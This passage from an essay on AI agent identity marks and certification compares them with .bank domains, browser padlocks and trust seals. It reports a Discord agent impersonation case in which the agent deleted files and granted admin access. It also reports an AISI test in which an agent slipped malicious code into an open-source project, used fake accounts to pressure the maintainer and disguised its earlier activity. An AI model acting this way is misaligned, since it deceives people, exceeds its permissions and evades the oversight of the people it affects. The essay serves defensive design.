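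The prefix works much like .bank. No outsider can use it, but a programmer who leaves it off gets the impostor's package. We can't tell from these reports how often the prefix protects people, because nobody files a report when a programmer looks for it and installs the right tool.

### Why identity vouches for less in an agent

From a .bank name, customers can infer something about how the bank will behave, as well as who holds the name, because other institutions police the bank's behaviour. fTLD admits only banks that a government regulates, and regulators continue to examine a bank after it gets the name. If the bank fails, deposit insurance covers at least some of its customers' money. An AI agent's owner may be a well-known company, but no comparable supervisor examines the agent.

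An agent's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Its maker can replace the model overnight. The company running it can give it new instructions or remove its safeguards. The agent's behavior also depends partly on the text it reads, which may come from a stranger.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how a researcher impersonated an AI agent's owner on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names but each account has a permanent ID. When the researcher used the owner's display name in a channel already shared with the agent, the agent checked the ID and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false name and followed instructions to shut down its system, delete files and hand over administrator access. A certificate naming the agent's owner would have been accurate throughout, but it would not have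 helped.

A more serious case involved models from leading developers. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity tests on agents that had internet access and whose safeguards against hacking were off. AISI's report, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Pinsent Masons names the models responsible as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

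In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The Decoder reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours, and that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly questioned the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI isn't aware of any harm, but tbreak reports that AISI had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a person in the real world.

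AISI knew who had made the model and who was running it, so a mark naming both would have been accurate. The maintainer wouldn't have seen it, because the agent worked through accounts that posed as people. The project was safe because the maintainer examined the code, which would have been necessary whoever sent it.

According to tbreak, Anthropic replied that the test conditions were "not representative of any of our production models", and OpenAI made a similar point. This is a fair reason not to expect the same conduct from the products people buy. But it also means that users can't predict what an agent will do from its model's name alone, because the name doesn't show which safeguards are on.

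### Who needs a mark they can see

The fake extensions are a good argument for some kind of visible mark. A person searching a store for a ChatGPT tool can't inspect the code and may find several products that look alike. A mark that reliably identified the genuine one would help because the person is already comparing listings and has a reason to look for it. It would help less when a stranger's agent calls or sends a message, because the person would first have to notice that the mark was missing.

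Supporters also argue that marks make owners accountable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that malicious uses would be harder to deal with if all agents acted anonymously. It compares agents with ride-hailing drivers, whose passengers feel safer because someone has checked the driver's identity. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a seller that wants future business and can't escape its record has less reason to exploit a customer now. The effect weakens if the seller can easily switch to a new identity or if a model update makes its record a poor guide to how it will behave.

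Accountability doesn't depend on ordinary users noticing the mark, though. Police can use a car's number plate to trace the driver after an accident, even though hardly any pedestrians read it before crossing the road. A signed record of who runs an agent could serve the same purpose even if only investigators looked at it. It would not have identified the agent in AISI's test, which used new accounts to hide its identity.

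*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), published by the Digital Trust Council, argues that companies that invest seriously in safety can't prove it to customers, so the market doesn't reward them, and that independent certification backed by evidence of good outcomes would let them stand out. The experiments by de Almeida and colleagues suggest that a certificate could win customers. But participants responded to a certificate for a system that didn't exist, so careless companies could also profit from one. A certifier that checked too little would attract such companies, as TRUSTe did.

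The main danger of a visible mark is that people will mistake a narrow check for a general promise, as many did with the padlock. There are already signs of this with AI. De Almeida and colleagues used a scale with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." Certified systems averaged 4.69 on that scale and uncertified ones 3.75, although no expert panel can certify that a program cares about anyone. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the scale also covers integrity, which a certificate could support.

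Tausch and colleagues cite an older example of a seal for online shops that covered only business and security practices but led customers to expect better products. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label about a model's performance, but a shopper in a hurry may not make that distinction.

Even the label "verified AI agent" could mislead. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that authenticating an agent's identity does not prove that a language model is taking part in the interaction. The key holder could be running a simple script, or a person could be typing. And when an agent deals only with websites and other agents, no person sees its badge.

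### What a useful mark would need

A mark would need to make a narrow claim that somebody has checked. "Pellwick runs this assistant" is such a claim, while "trusted assistant" invites the mistake most people made about the padlock. Companies may prefer a vague label unless a store or regulator sets the words, because an honest one may do little as advertising. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which may be why the certificate attracted no extra trust.

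A mark on an AI agent would also need to expire. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written university course materials, students used the "verified" label as a shortcut and trusted the tutor who had done the checking. The study warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checks become cursory or a model update changes the material. It recommends recording who checked what, and when.

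OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 other users. The experts preferred a new check of certified systems after each update, while the others preferred a yearly check. If a company had its agent certified every January and replaced the model every two months, then for ten months of the year the certificate would describe a model that the company had already replaced.

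A certificate that named the exact version would expire with each release, so it would not have covered the sixteenth version of postmark-mcp. But repeated checks cost money, and a company that pays for each one may release fewer security fixes. Identity needs checking less often than conduct because a company changes its name and ownership less often than its model. A mark that showed both identity and conduct would need a separate date for each.

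Revocation has to be quick and reach everyone who relies on the mark. A malicious extension still had Google's "Featured" badge a day after OX Security reported it. Under Web Bot Auth, a website with a saved list of keys may accept a stolen key for about a day after the key's owner deletes it. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so software should look up the mark's current status before a payment or a change of access, even if it relies on a saved copy for ordinary browsing.

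Software should do most of the checking, since people in the Chrome experiment behaved almost exactly the same when the EV label disappeared. But software can check the wrong thing. The agent on Discord was safe when it relied on the permanent account ID but vulnerable when it relied on the display name. Similarly, a program that installs tools could compare each tool's full name, including the prefix, with the official package's, instead of comparing only the part that an impostor can copy.

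When a check fails, the software should interrupt the user instead of just omitting the badge. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people treated a product with no label as average. De Almeida and colleagues saw lower ratings when they stated that a system had no certificate, but the labels on the flattering AI suggest that a statement people can ignore won't change much. The software could instead stop a payment, or require the user to confirm before it opens the conversation.

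Warnings that interrupt people work only if they are rare. Chrome could begin to warn about every unencrypted public site because nearly all page visits already used encryption. Most requests from agents carry no signature, so a warning about every unsigned agent would mostly interrupt people dealing with honest agents, and users would learn to click through it. A narrower rule would be easier to introduce. If Larkmoor had published the identities of its own agents, a phone or browser could warn Larkmoor's customers only when an agent claimed to be from Larkmoor and failed the check.

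That rule would catch impostors but not a genuine agent that misbehaves. A warning about misbehaviour would have to come from monitoring what the agent does. The Record reports that during AISI's test, a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to help with social engineering and account compromise, then resumed the summary. A system that paused the agent at that moment and alerted a person might have shortened the attack, though one refusal isn't enough to estimate how many false alarms such a system would raise.
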